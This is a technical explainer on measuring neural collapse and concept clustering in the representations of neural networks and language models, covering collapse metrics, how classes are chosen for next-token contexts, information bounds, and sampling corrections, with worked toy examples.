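# Measuring collapse and concept clustering in neural network representations

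## What collapse metrics measure, with a small example

Collapse metrics measure how the internal vectors of a trained neural network fall into groups. Some compare the spread within a group with the distance between groups. Others measure how evenly the groups lie around their common centre, or how well they line up with the network's output weights. The name comes from neural collapse, a pattern that *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reported in image classifiers. Late in training, all training images of one kind ended up at almost the same point, and the points for different kinds were equally far apart. Later work has applied the same measurements to language models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes neural collapse from the unrelated "model collapse", the decline of generative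 models that learn from their own output.

### From representation to probability

Every layer of a classifier network except the last helps turn the input into a vector of d numbers, called the input's representation. The last layer computes one score per class from that vector. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) also uses "representation" to mean the output of the second-to-last layer. One can take a representation at any other layer too, but the classical results concern the second-to-last layer.

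A language model fits the same description. Its input is a context, the text up to a given position, and its classes are the tokens of its vocabulary, which are words and pieces of words. The model computes one vector h per position. The last step, which Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, call the unembedding, multiplies h by a matrix W with one row per token. The row of token c, written w_c, gives that token's score, or logit, as a dot product. The softmax function then turns the K logits into probabilities:

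z_c = w_c · h

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this property to compress output layers in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. They subtract the same vector from every row of W, which shifts all logits at a position equally and leaves the predictions unchanged. The rows therefore have no unique position relative to the origin, which complicates comparing them with representations.

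Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p_y over the training text, where y is the token that actually came next. For a single context, the loss falls fastest when h moves in the direction

w_y − (p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2 + … + p_K w_K),

that is, the row of the correct token minus the average row under the current prediction. Training thus pulls all contexts with the same next token towards the same row. This is the simplest reason to expect groups at all.

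### Why measure grouping

The output layer is linear, so it can only separate classes that earlier layers have already made linearly separable. The way representations group therefore shows which differences between inputs are still present when they reach the output layer. In language models, some of these groups correspond to meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a model on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Words and contexts related to animals grouped on one side and those related to plants on the other, although the data did not label either category. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) describes the mechanism in controlled settings, where contexts that allow exactly the same set of next tokens become closely aligned and contexts whose sets do not overlap show little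 correlation.

Grouping also matters in practice when someone freezes a network and teaches it a new distinction from a handful of labelled examples. According to *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), the error then depends on how much each class spreads along the line that separates the classes, and spread in other directions does little harm. A class with a large total spread can therefore still be easy to tell apart from its neighbours, so it matters which kind of spread a metric measures.

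### Means, covariances and angles

The inputs are divided into K classes, with n_c inputs in class c. The class mean μ_c is the average of the representations in class c. The global mean μ_G is the average over either all inputs or all class means, and the two agree when all classes have the same size. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives every token's mean the same weight, while *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) weights each mean by the number of times the token occurs. Centring means subtracting μ_G from every vector.

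The norm ‖v‖ of a vector v is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The within-class variance of a class is the average squared distance of its representations from μ_c. This is a single number and contains nothing about direction. Covariance matrices keep the direction. For classes of equal size, Papyan and colleagues use

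Σ_W = average over all inputs of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

The within-class covariance Σ_W and the between-class covariance Σ_B are both d × d matrices. The diagonal of Σ_W holds the variance of each coordinate around the class means, and the other entries show which coordinates vary together. Σ_B does the same for the class means around the global mean. The two matrices sum to the total covariance of the data, so all variation is either within classes or between them. The trace of Σ_W, which is the sum of its diagonal, is the within-class variance averaged over the classes.

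A simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, is a set of K centred vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines all equal −1/(K−1). Two such vectors point in opposite directions. Three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin (cosine −1/2), and four to the corners of a regular tetrahedron (cosine −1/3). A simplex ETF spreads its vectors as widely as possible, in the sense that no set of K vectors can have a lower common cosine. If K unit vectors share the pairwise cosine q, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)q. A squared length cannot be negative, so q is at least −1/(K−1). With many classes, this bound is close to zero, so the vectors are almost at right angles.

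### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets, with equally many training images in each class, and kept the best run for each of the 21 combinations. They went on training long after the networks had classified practically every training image correctly, a stretch they call the terminal phase. Four things happened together as the loss approached zero:

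1. Variability collapse (NC1). Σ_W shrinks towards zero, so that each representation moves onto its class mean.
2. Convergence to a simplex ETF (NC2). The centred class means approach equal length and equal, maximal angles.
3. Self-duality (NC3). Each class's output weight vector comes to point the same way as its centred class mean.
4. Nearest class mean (NC4). The network's decision comes to coincide with a simple rule: pick the class whose mean lies closest to the representation.

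The properties are not independent. Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two imply the other two, provided the output layer is optimal for the representations it receives. The step from NC3 to NC4 is short. The squared distance from h to a class mean expands to

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(μ_c − μ_G) · (h − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

The first term is the same for all classes, and under NC2 the last term is too. The closest class mean is therefore the one with the largest dot product in the middle term, and by NC3 its class has the highest score.

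Zhu and colleagues studied a simplified model that discards the layers below the representation and lets the optimiser set each representation freely. With the usual penalty on large weights, the only global minima of the loss are simplex ETFs, and every other stationary point has a direction in which the loss decreases. This result explains why such different networks arrive at the same arrangement. However, the model contains no inputs, so it cannot account for similarity between them. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) stress that cars therefore lie exactly as far from trucks as from dogs at full collapse, when representations retain only the labels of their inputs.

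That is less clearly desirable than the early reports suggested. During the terminal phase, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations Papyan and colleagues tested and fell in the other three, two of them on ImageNet, the largest dataset. The median change across all 21 was a gain of about 0.35 percentage points. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or on new tasks.

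### Four conditions, and how language modelling breaks them

Wu and Papyan list four conditions under which one can expect neural collapse. The image experiments met all of them, and ordinary language modelling meets none.

A simplex ETF of K vectors needs K − 1 dimensions, so d-dimensional representations allow at most d + 1 classes. Kadav and colleagues count 248,320 output rows in Qwen3.5 4B, a small language model from Alibaba, which is far above the limit for its representations of 2,560 numbers.

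The classes must also be balanced, because the symmetric figure is optimal only when every class has equal weight in the loss. But *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Chung and Kim, 2025) found that the 2,500 most frequent words make up about 75% of the text in two large collections of English web pages.

For collapse, identical or nearly identical inputs should always have the same label, because one point cannot sit on two class means at once. Wu and Papyan trained their models on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories. More than half of these texts begin with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma, so the same input has more than one next-token label.

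Finally, training must drive the loss close to zero. Language models usually see their training text only once or a few times. The small models Chung and Kim trained still had a loss of about 3 nats per word, which means they typically assigned the correct word a probability of about 5%.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a long context almost never occurs twice, so nearly every context in the training data has exactly one next token, just as each image in a labeled dataset has one label. This is consistent with Wu and Papyan's ambiguity condition, which also covers contexts that are merely similar. But it means that ambiguity in long texts depends on which contexts the network represents alike, and cannot be measured by counting repeated contexts. Abrahao goes further and argues that spread within a group is stored information, whereas others treat it as unfinished collapse. If the choice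 between the tokens of a category depends on the context, the representations cannot all be identical, because the output layer would then make the same choice every time. He proves a lower bound on the spread for categories of two tokens and conjectures one for larger categories.

Class means can still be ordered when there are too many classes for a simplex ETF. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimal arrangements for K between d + 2 and 2d, in a model where all vectors have length 1 and the softmax is extremely sharp. The optimal arrangements are those in which every two weight vectors are at least 90° apart. An earlier result cited in the paper shows that if K grows without limit while d stays fixed, the vectors spread evenly over the whole sphere. Qwen3.5 4B, with 97 tokens per dimension, is far outside the theorem's range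 and much closer to this second case. A score that measures distance from the simplex ETF sets a target that such a model cannot reach with any amount of training.

The metrics can still be computed for a language model, because each formula works on any set of vectors with class labels, however the network was trained. But language models normally fall short of full collapse, so a value that shows this does not by itself indicate a defect.

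### Three classes in the plane

The example below uses a toy language model with d = 2, a vocabulary of three tokens (A, B and C), and six contexts, two for each next token. The data are small enough to check every later formula by hand.

| Class | Representations | Class mean | Within-class variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) and (3, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 |
| B | (−2, 4) and (−2, 2) | (−2, 3) | 1 |
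| C | (−2, −2) and (−2, −4) | (−2, −3) | 1 |

Each point lies at distance 1 from its class mean, so the variances are 1. The global mean is (0, 0), so the data are already centred.

With three classes in two dimensions, K equals d + 1, the largest number of classes for which a simplex ETF fits. The class means in the example nearly form one. If A stayed at (4, 0), the other two means would have to be at about (−2, 3.46) and (−2, −3.46) to complete an equilateral triangle around the origin, but they are slightly too close to the horizontal axis. The classes also differ in the direction of their spread. The points of A vary horizontally, along the line from the global mean to A, while those of B and C vary vertically, along the line between the means of B and C. A metric that adds up spread in all directions treats the three classes alike, but one that measures spread only along the line between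 two class means does not.

### The families of metrics

Kothapalli's (2022) review, *Neural Collapse*, gives one score for each of the four properties, and every score goes to zero at full collapse. Work on language models has added other measures. Wu and Papyan replace the variability score with one that compares classes pair by pair. Abrahao splits the total variance into shares and checks his scores against artificial data. Zhao and colleagues compare whole tables of similarities between inputs.

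| Family | Question it answers | Value at full collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Class-distance-normalised variance (CDNV) | How large is the spread of two classes relative to the distance between their means? | 0 |
| Covariance ratio | How large is the within-class covariance relative to the between-class covariance, over all classes at once? | 0 |
| Variance shares | What fraction of the total variance lies within classes, and what fraction between them? | 0 within, 1 between |
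| Coefficient of variation of the norms (standard deviation divided by mean) | How unequal are the lengths of the centred class means? | 0 |
| Pairwise cosines | Are the angles between centred class means equal, and as wide as possible? | −1/(K−1) for every pair |
| Alignment with the output weights | Does each output row point the same way as its centred class mean? | cosine of 1 |
| Nearest-mean agreement | How often does the output layer choose the class with the closest mean? | 100% |
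| Comparison of similarity tables | Do similarities between inputs follow the labels alone, or also shared meaning? | labels alone |
| Null models | Would data without the structure in question give the same score? | no fixed value |

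## Choosing the classes when a context has many plausible continuations

Every collapse metric needs class labels, and changing the labels can change the result even when the network stays the same. In the three-class example, B and C each have a within-class variance of 1. If B and C are both nouns, grouping contexts by the next token's part of speech merges their four points into one class with mean (−2, 0) and variance 10.

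Image datasets come with labels, but for text the researcher has to choose the classes. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) gives the example of "the cat sat on the", where the next token could be "mat", "floor" or "couch". The training text contains only one of these at that position. Researchers can group contexts by the token that did follow, the set of tokens that could have followed, or some property of those tokens, and the resulting groups differ.

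### The token that followed

The simplest rule puts two contexts in the same class if the same token follows both in the text. Wu and Papyan applied it to all 29,233 tokens that occur in TinyStories. One pass over the text gives the class means, and another gives the within-class variances.

Next-token labels require no annotation, training already uses them, and each class has its own unembedding row to compare with the class mean. But the classes vary widely in size. In TinyStories they contain 16,000 contexts on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. A class can also mix very different contexts. A comma, for example, follows opening phrases, items in a list and reported speech, and the mean of their representations may lie in a region that contains none of them. A more basic problem is that similar or even identical contexts end up in different classes when different tokens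 follow them.

### Why next-token classes overlap

Suppose there are only two types of context, X and Y. The network has collapsed each type completely, so all X contexts sit at a point x and all Y contexts at a point y, a distance D apart. Tokens a and b can each follow both types. Let p be the share of class a's cases that are of type X, and q the same share for class b. Both class means then lie on the line between x and y:

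μ_a = p x + (1 − p) y

μ_b = q x + (1 − q) y

In class a, a share p of the cases lies at distance (1 − p)D from the mean, and a share 1 − p lies at distance pD. The within-class variance is therefore

p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D² = p(1 − p)D²

and that of class b is q(1 − q)D². The means differ by (p − q)(x − y), so their squared distance is (p − q)²D². The CDNV, which comes from *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021), is the average of the two variances divided by this squared distance:

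CDNV = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / [2(p − q)²]

The distance D cancels, so the result does not depend on how far apart training moves the two points. For p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, the CDNV is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. For 0.9 and 0.1 it falls to 0.14, and for 0.6 and 0.4 it rises to 6. It is zero only if one share is 1 and the other is 0, meaning no type of context has both continuations. So a next-token score above zero can come entirely from ambiguity in the text, even if the representations of each type are as tight as possible.

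"Once upon a time" in TinyStories is a real example, since a comma follows it in about three quarters of cases. Call this phrase X, and suppose the token b follows it in the remaining cases. The shares p and q are the fractions of commas and of b tokens that come after X, so they also depend on what else the text contains. Suppose an equally frequent context Y has the opposite proportions. Three out of four commas then come after X, so p is 0.75, q is 0.25 and the CDNV is 0.75. If b always followed Y, all commas would come after X (p = 1), but so would a fifth of the b tokens (q = 0.2). The CDNV would still be 0.125, so one ambiguous context is enough to prevent full collapse.

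### Weighting contexts by predicted probability

Instead of assigning each context to one class, one can let it belong to every class in proportion to the model's prediction. If p_c(h) is the probability of token c given the representation h, the class mean becomes

μ_c = sum of p_c(h) h over all contexts / sum of p_c(h) over all contexts

and the within-class variance uses the same weights. Abrahao applies this idea to categories of tokens. In one version of his analysis, each context counts towards a category in proportion to the total probability of the category's tokens. In another, only contexts whose actual next token belongs to the category count. The two versions agree closely.

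Soft membership reduces the noise from observing a single continuation, and a rare token gets contributions from all the places where it could have occurred. But soft membership does not remove the overlap. In the symmetric example with X and Y, a model with correct predictions gives the comma a probability of 0.75 after X and 0.25 after Y, so the weights reproduce p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, and the CDNV is again 0.75.

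The weights also depend on the model under study, so two models get different classes on the same text, and part of the difference between their scores may come from their predictions. Zucchet and colleagues found that models learn a next-token distribution less accurately the more ambiguous it is, so the weights are least reliable for the contexts that motivate soft membership. The weighting also affects comparisons with the output layer by construction. Because the probability of token c rises with w_c · h, representations that point towards w_c get more weight, which moves the class mean closer to that unembedding row.

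### Contexts that allow the same tokens

The overlap disappears if the class depends on the whole set of possible continuations. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* lists the distinct contexts in a training text and counts which tokens follow each of them. The tokens with a count above zero are the context's support set. Contexts with the same support set form a class, even if the tokens occur in different proportions. In the animal and plant sentences of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, for example, one support set consists of dog, wolf, cat, tiger, sparrow, eagle, trout and shark. The contexts that allow exactly these eight words form a class, which could be called "animals".

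Two contexts in such a class can still require different predictions. Suppose both allow only "mat" and "floor", with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 in the first context and the reverse in the second. The logit of "mat" must be ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than that of "floor" in the first context and 1.10 lower in the second. Identical representations would give identical logits, so the two contexts must have different representations.

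*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* resolves this by splitting the logits into two parts. One part contains the differences among the allowed tokens and stays finite, because the probabilities in the data fix it. The other part raises the allowed tokens together above all the rest and grows without limit as the penalty on large weights goes to zero. Only the growing part is the same for both contexts. It can be isolated by replacing the logits of each context's allowed tokens with their average, which projects the logits onto the subspace where those tokens have equal logits. For the tokens "mat", "floor" and "sun", logits of (10.55, 9.45, 0) and (9.45, 10.55, 0) both become (10, 10, 0).

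This is why the paper uses the term "subspace collapse". As the shared part comes to dominate, the cosine between the two full representations approaches 1. The difference that encodes the probabilities remains, so a distance-based score may stay above zero even when an angle-based score shows full alignment.

The paper also proposes an approximation for contexts whose support sets only partly overlap. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the similarity of two contexts is roughly the number of tokens their sets share, minus the product of the set sizes divided by V. For example, with a vocabulary of ten tokens and sets of three, the similarity after scaling to cosines is 1 for identical sets, 0.52 for sets that share two tokens, 0.05 for sets that share one, and −0.43 for sets that share none. The evidence for this approximation is mainly experimental.

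A single rare continuation changes a context's support set and therefore its class, so Zucchet and colleagues prefer to measure ambiguity by the effective support size. This is the exponential of the entropy of the next-token distribution, and it equals k for k equally likely tokens. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 give an effective size of 1.75. Moving 0.01 from the less likely token to ten others, divided equally, increases the ordinary support from 2 to 12 tokens but the effective size only to 1.87. The effective size cannot replace the support set as a class label because it does not identify the possible tokens, but it can separate nearly deterministic contexts from ambiguous ones before one computes a next-token score.

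Sampling causes a more serious difficulty. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that support sets are small partly because a text contains only some of the valid continuations. A context that occurs once has a support set of one token, and if all contexts occur once, the support-set classes are the same as the next-token classes. The experiments therefore use short contexts. One dataset from TinyStories has 104 words and about 3,050 five-word contexts, of which only about 400 are distinct.

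The theory also requires representations with at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, which large models do not have. The output layer needs far fewer dimensions just to express the distributions. Zucchet and colleagues prove that it can represent every uniform distribution over k tokens if the representations have at least 2k dimensions. Qwen3.5 4B has 2,560 dimensions, which is enough for sets of up to 1,280 tokens. But this expressiveness result does not establish that training aligns the representations of contexts with the same support.

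Contexts with the same next-token distribution can still differ in what comes later. "The capital of France, as everyone" and "The capital of Spain, as everyone" both continue with "knows", but the sentences diverge two words later. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) groups contexts by the distribution over their entire future and calls these groups predictive states. If a system carries forward only its current state, merging two predictive states with the same next-token distribution would worsen its predictions at some later point. A transformer can attend to earlier positions, so it need not store all of this information in the latest vector, but some of the spread within a support-set class may still be information about later tokens. Predictive states are hard to use with natural text because one cannot list all possible futures of a context.

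### Grammatical and semantic categories

One can also use broader classes by labeling each context with the part of speech of its next token. Abrahao uses a standard set of part-of-speech tags meant to work across languages, and also 25 supersenses from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Supersenses are broad categories such as animal, food or motion. Linguists created both sets of labels without looking at any network's representations, so if the representations group by these labels, the grouping cannot be a by-product of how someone chose the classes.

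The procedure's main weakness is that it assigns one category to each token of the vocabulary. "Light" can be a noun, a verb or an adjective, and "chicken" is both an animal and a food. A token that is only a piece of a word may have no natural category. Tagging each occurrence in its sentence would help with parts of speech, but the tag would depend on later words, which the model cannot use when it makes the prediction.

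The category of the next token can be ambiguous too. "Mat", "floor" and "couch" are all nouns, but the sentence about the cat could also continue with the adjective "old". In the four models Abrahao examined, uncertainty about the part of speech accounted for slightly more than half of the cross-entropy loss, and the choice of a token within its part of speech accounted for the other 46–48%. The two-type calculation therefore also applies to part-of-speech classes, with categories in place of tokens.

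### Classes from clustering

If no suitable list of categories exists, an algorithm can find groups in the vectors. Abrahao applies k-means to the class means of the individual tokens, using 10, 20 or 50 clusters. The algorithm assigns each mean to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. With 10 clusters, runs from different starting points gave similar groupings, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.76, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. The groupings only partly matched parts of speech, with a V-measure of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

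To cluster words, Zhao and Thrampoulidis centre a table of which tokens can follow which contexts, then use singular value decomposition to split it into ranked patterns. Each pattern gives every word a positive or negative weight, and words with the same signs on the first few patterns form a cluster. Using more patterns makes the clusters finer. In the animal and plant data, one pattern separates animals from plants, adding another narrows the animals to mammals, and adding one more narrows the mammals to felines. With five to seven patterns, the clusters on simplified TinyStories data included past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. Those on simplified Wikipedia text included months, numbers and units of measurement.

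Such clusters can reveal groups that nobody thought to list. But the first patterns on their own mostly had no clear meaning, and the k-means examples that Zhao and Thrampoulidis show are a selection from 32 or 64 clusters. The sign rule also divides words whose weights are close to zero, so a tiny difference can decide the class of a word that has little to do with the pattern. K-means on representations minimises within-class variance, which is the quantity that the metric then reports. A low value is therefore expected even without meaningful groups, and needs to be compared with a null model.

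### Known attributes in synthetic languages

In an artificial language, the experimenter knows every relevant attribute because the rules of the language specify it. One language used by Zhao and colleagues has two colours and four shapes. Each of its 800 inputs consists of a unique identification number, a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape. For instance, the input "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". There are eight labels, and the network never receives "red" or "circle" as separate labels. That input belongs to the class of red things, the class of circles and the class of red circles, so the experimenter can measure the three groupings separately on the same vectors.

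To measure grouping by attribute, Zhao and colleagues divide the variance within attribute groups by the variance of the group means. The score needs a baseline because it does not go to zero when the network collapses by label. Suppose each of the eight labels has shrunk to a point, with a squared distance of 2 between any two points. The variance of n such points is (n − 1)/n, which gives 7/8 for all eight labels and 3/4 for the four red ones. The variance of the two colour means is the remaining 1/8, so the score for colour is (3/4)/(1/8) = 6. For shapes, with two labels each, it is (1/2)/(3/8) ≈ 1.33. Zhao and colleagues divide the measured score by the value at full label collapse, so a result below 1 indicates attribute structure beyond the labels.

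The result is hard to compare between networks of different widths. Low-dimensional representations lie close together anyway, which can lower the variance within groups even if the network has not organised them by attribute. Zhao and colleagues therefore rely mainly on comparing whole similarity tables. Experiments with synthetic languages also don't show whether the same attributes organise the representations in a model of natural text, where many attributes interact and nobody has a complete list.

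### An information floor for categories

A broad category cannot collapse completely when the choice of token within it depends on the context. Abrahao's information floor is a lower bound on the resulting spread in a category with two tokens.

Let u = w_a − w_b be the difference between their unembedding rows, and let R be an upper limit on its length. If the next token is one of the two, the model's probability for a is q(h) = σ(u · h), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Let q̄ be the average of q(h) over the contexts of the category. The information I is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q(h) from q̄. It measures, in nats, how much the context reduces the uncertainty about the choice between a and b. With Var(h) for the average squared distance of the contexts from their common mean, the floor is

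Var(h) ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

The proof has three steps:

1. For two outcomes, the divergence of q from q̄ is at most (q − q̄)² / (q̄(1 − q̄)). Averaging over contexts gives Var(q) ≥ q̄(1 − q̄) I.
2. The slope of σ is at most 1/4. If u · h differs by t between two contexts, q differs by at most t/4. Hence Var(u · h) ≥ 16 Var(q).
3. The variance of h along one direction cannot exceed its total variance, so R² Var(h) ≥ Var(u · h).

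Suppose two contexts are equally frequent, and the model's probability for a is 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other. Then q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.131 nats, so with R = 1 the floor is 16 × 0.25 × 0.131 = 0.52. The predictions actually require a larger spread, because u · h must be 1.10 in the first context and −1.10 in the second. These values have a variance of 1.21, so the representations need at least that much variance.

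With R = 2, both numbers shrink to a quarter. A network can therefore lower the floor by moving its output rows further apart. The floor applies to the absolute spread of the representations, not to a ratio such as the CDNV.

Abrahao tested the inequality on the quantity in step 2, the variance of u · h, which is the variance of the difference between two logits. He took the dominant token pair in each of many categories, 286 pairs in total, from GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 1.5B. The inequality held for all of them, as it had to, since the proof covers any set of contexts and any output layer of this form. The count therefore mainly confirms that the computation was correct. The more informative result is that the median variance was 21 times its floor, so the bound explains only a small part of the spread in real models, although it establishes that some spread is necessary. The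 variance and the information had a rank correlation of 0.94, which is unsurprising because both are functions of the same logit difference.

For categories of more than two tokens, the lower bound on the spread is only a conjecture. Abrahao expects it to have the same form, with a constant roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of tokens when the tokens are about equally frequent. He estimates that the constant for categories of about 500 tokens would be 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than for two. Even if the general bound were proved, it would give little indication of how large the spread in a real category should be.

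The floor also allows next-token classes to collapse. Suppose the context always determines whether a or b comes next. All contexts before a could then sit at one point and all contexts before b at another. Each token class would have zero variance, and the distance between the two points would provide the spread that the floor requires within the category. Only overlap between the tokens' contexts prevents the token classes from collapsing fully.

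### One label per context

That overlap is less certain than it looks, because long contexts rarely repeat in the training data. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared word sequences in generated text with the models' training data. Most sequences of five or more words were new, as were almost all sequences of more than six. At lengths below six, ordinary text from the test sets contained even more new sequences than the generated text. Even "Once upon a time" is rarely a complete context, because Wu and Papyan pack their stories into fixed-length chunks, and in the middle of a chunk the phrase follows the end of another story.

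In practice, then, most training labels are one-hot, meaning that one token has probability 1 and all others have 0. A network with enough capacity could place each training context individually, next to the others with the same label. In the two-type calculation, p would be 1, q would be 0 and the CDNV would be zero. The small networks of Zhao and colleagues, trained for 10,000 epochs on languages with one label per input, moved towards this state when they were large enough.

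The information floor still holds under this argument, and it even rises. If the context fully determines the choice between two equally frequent tokens, I reaches its maximum of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. With R = 1, this raises the floor for the category from 0.52 to 2.77.

Using next-token classes raises the question of whether the network keeps all contexts apart. A language model has to predict new text from its similarity to the training text. Suppose a network maps two contexts that each occur once in the training text to the same vector, and one continues with "mat" and the other with "floor". One loss term pulls the vector towards the output-layer row for "mat" and the other towards the row for "floor". The total pull is the same as for a single context that occurs twice, once with each continuation. Zucchet and colleagues obtain a similar result in a simplified model of the output layer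 with a small learning rate. Training on single sampled tokens instead of the full distribution adds noise to the logits but leaves their average course almost unchanged.

One-hot labels therefore make full collapse possible on the training data, but not likely in a model that generalises. Training cannot produce full collapse on new text, because the network computes the representation before the next token is known and so cannot separate contexts by a continuation that they do not determine. A next-token score on training text may partly reflect memorisation, whereas a score on held-out text is affected by the ambiguity of the language. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first few tokens of a text form contexts that do repeat with different continuations. They leave open whether these short contexts help a model to learn meaningful groups or are too few to matter.

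### Matching the classes to the question

| Question | Suitable classes | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How close does a language model come to the collapse seen in image classifiers? | Next token | Ambiguity alone keeps the score above zero; training and held-out text can give different results |
| Do contexts in which a token is likely lie close together, even if it did not occur? | Soft membership | To compare several models, take the weights from one fixed model |
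| Do contexts with the same possible continuations converge? | Support sets | Use short contexts that occur many times, and measure angles or projected logits |
| Do representations reflect grammar or meaning? | Part of speech or WordNet supersense | Exclude tokens with several common uses, or check them separately |
| Are there groups that no existing list contains? | k-means or sign clusters | Fix the number of clusters in advance and run the same procedure on a null model |
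| Does a network discover attributes that its labels do not name? | Attributes of a synthetic language | Compare networks of the same width |

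## Sampling contexts and correcting for small classes

After choosing the classes, a researcher runs text through the model, sorts the representations by class and computes a mean and a variance for each class. Both are estimates from a limited sample. A mean computed from few contexts is, on average, too far from the other means, so rare classes look better separated than they are.

### Collecting the representations

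Abrahao packs WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into sequences of 512 tokens and runs them through 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. For every token that occurs at least 50 times as the next token, he stores the number of contexts, their mean and the variance of each coordinate.

The minimum count limits how much of the vocabulary the measurement covers. In the validation split of WikiText-103, only about 500 to 560 token types per model meet it. Abrahao took 50,000 sequences, or 25.6 million positions, from the training split, which raised the number to between 24,000 and 26,000. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this raises coverage from about 1% to about half. Any method that later needs a mean for every token has to fill in the missing means, which can create artefacts. The choice of corpus mattered less. On a sample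 of the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text, the variance shares stayed within a few percentage points of those for Wikipedia.

Storing 25.6 million vectors of 2,048 four-byte numbers would take about 210 gigabytes. Wu and Papyan's two passes avoid this by keeping only running totals for each class. Below, μ̂_c is the class mean estimated in the first pass, and σ_c² is the variance measured in the second, which is the sum of the squared distances from μ̂_c divided by n_c.

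The variance equals the average squared norm minus the squared norm of the mean, so in principle one pass over the data is enough to compute it. For class A in the three-class example, the formula gives 17 − 16 = 1. But if one coordinate is always close to 10,000, a variance of 1 is lost to rounding, because the coordinate's square is close to 100 million, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart.

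A study that follows a model through training should also check that the saved versions differ. In an earlier pipeline, Abrahao requested eight versions of Pythia-2.8B from different points in training and received the final model every time, without an error message. He noticed because the scores never changed. For OLMo-2, another open model, he compared fingerprints of the weights and confirmed that all 14 versions were distinct.

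### Training text and held-out text

A network can show collapse on its training data without showing it on new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports that, for image classifiers on five datasets, the ratio of within-class variance to the spread of the class means came close to zero on the training images in many cases, but never on the test images. When the training set grew from 12,500 to 50,000 small photographs, the ratio fell on test images but rose on training images. The rise probably reflects when training stopped, since according to the paper the training ratio should reach zero for every training set size if training continued indefinitely.

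Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, followed individual examples in a four-layer network for handwritten digits. At first the network separated the training images of two digits, but new images of the same digits were widely spread and often on the wrong side. After 100,000 steps the training images had collapsed into single points. The new images were less spread out too, but test accuracy was still only 88%.

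The same paper proves a bound on the gap between the two variances for plain feedforward networks, but not for transformers. It first divides all representations by the largest norm that any input can produce. With high probability, the within-class variance on the training data then differs from that of the whole population by at most a term of order 1/√n_c, up to logarithmic factors, for all classes at once. Four times as many examples roughly halve the bound. The bound cannot serve as an error bar for a particular measurement, because its constant is unspecified and it grows with the network's weight matrices. The rescaling can weaken it further, because a few inputs with very large representations make every rescaled variance tiny, and the permitted difference may then exceed the variance itself.

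*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* proves a similar bound for the CDNV, the ratio of spread to squared distance for a pair of classes. The bound is compatible with the lack of collapse on test images because it becomes tight as the classes grow, whereas *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* keeps the training set fixed and increases only the training time.

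The gap should be smaller in language models that train on most of their text only once, because a network that makes less than one full pass through its data never fits the training set and so shouldn't collapse there in particular. The names of a dataset's splits are also a poor guide to what a model was trained on. Abrahao measured models that others had trained, and these may not have been trained on the training split of WikiText-103. In all eight models he measured on both splits, the CDNV between ten clusters of tokens was higher on the training split, for example 12.4 instead of 9.4 in Pythia-1B. But the training split also covered about 45 times as many token types, which may explain most of the difference. A cleaner comparison would use the same tokens on both sides, with equally many contexts for each, and would check whether the text was in the model's training data.

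### The layer and a few extreme dimensions

Abrahao uses representations from the second-to-last transformer layer. Wu and Papyan use the last layer's output, which the unembedding multiplies, so only this vector is directly comparable with the unembedding rows. Depth also affects the degree of collapse. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least.

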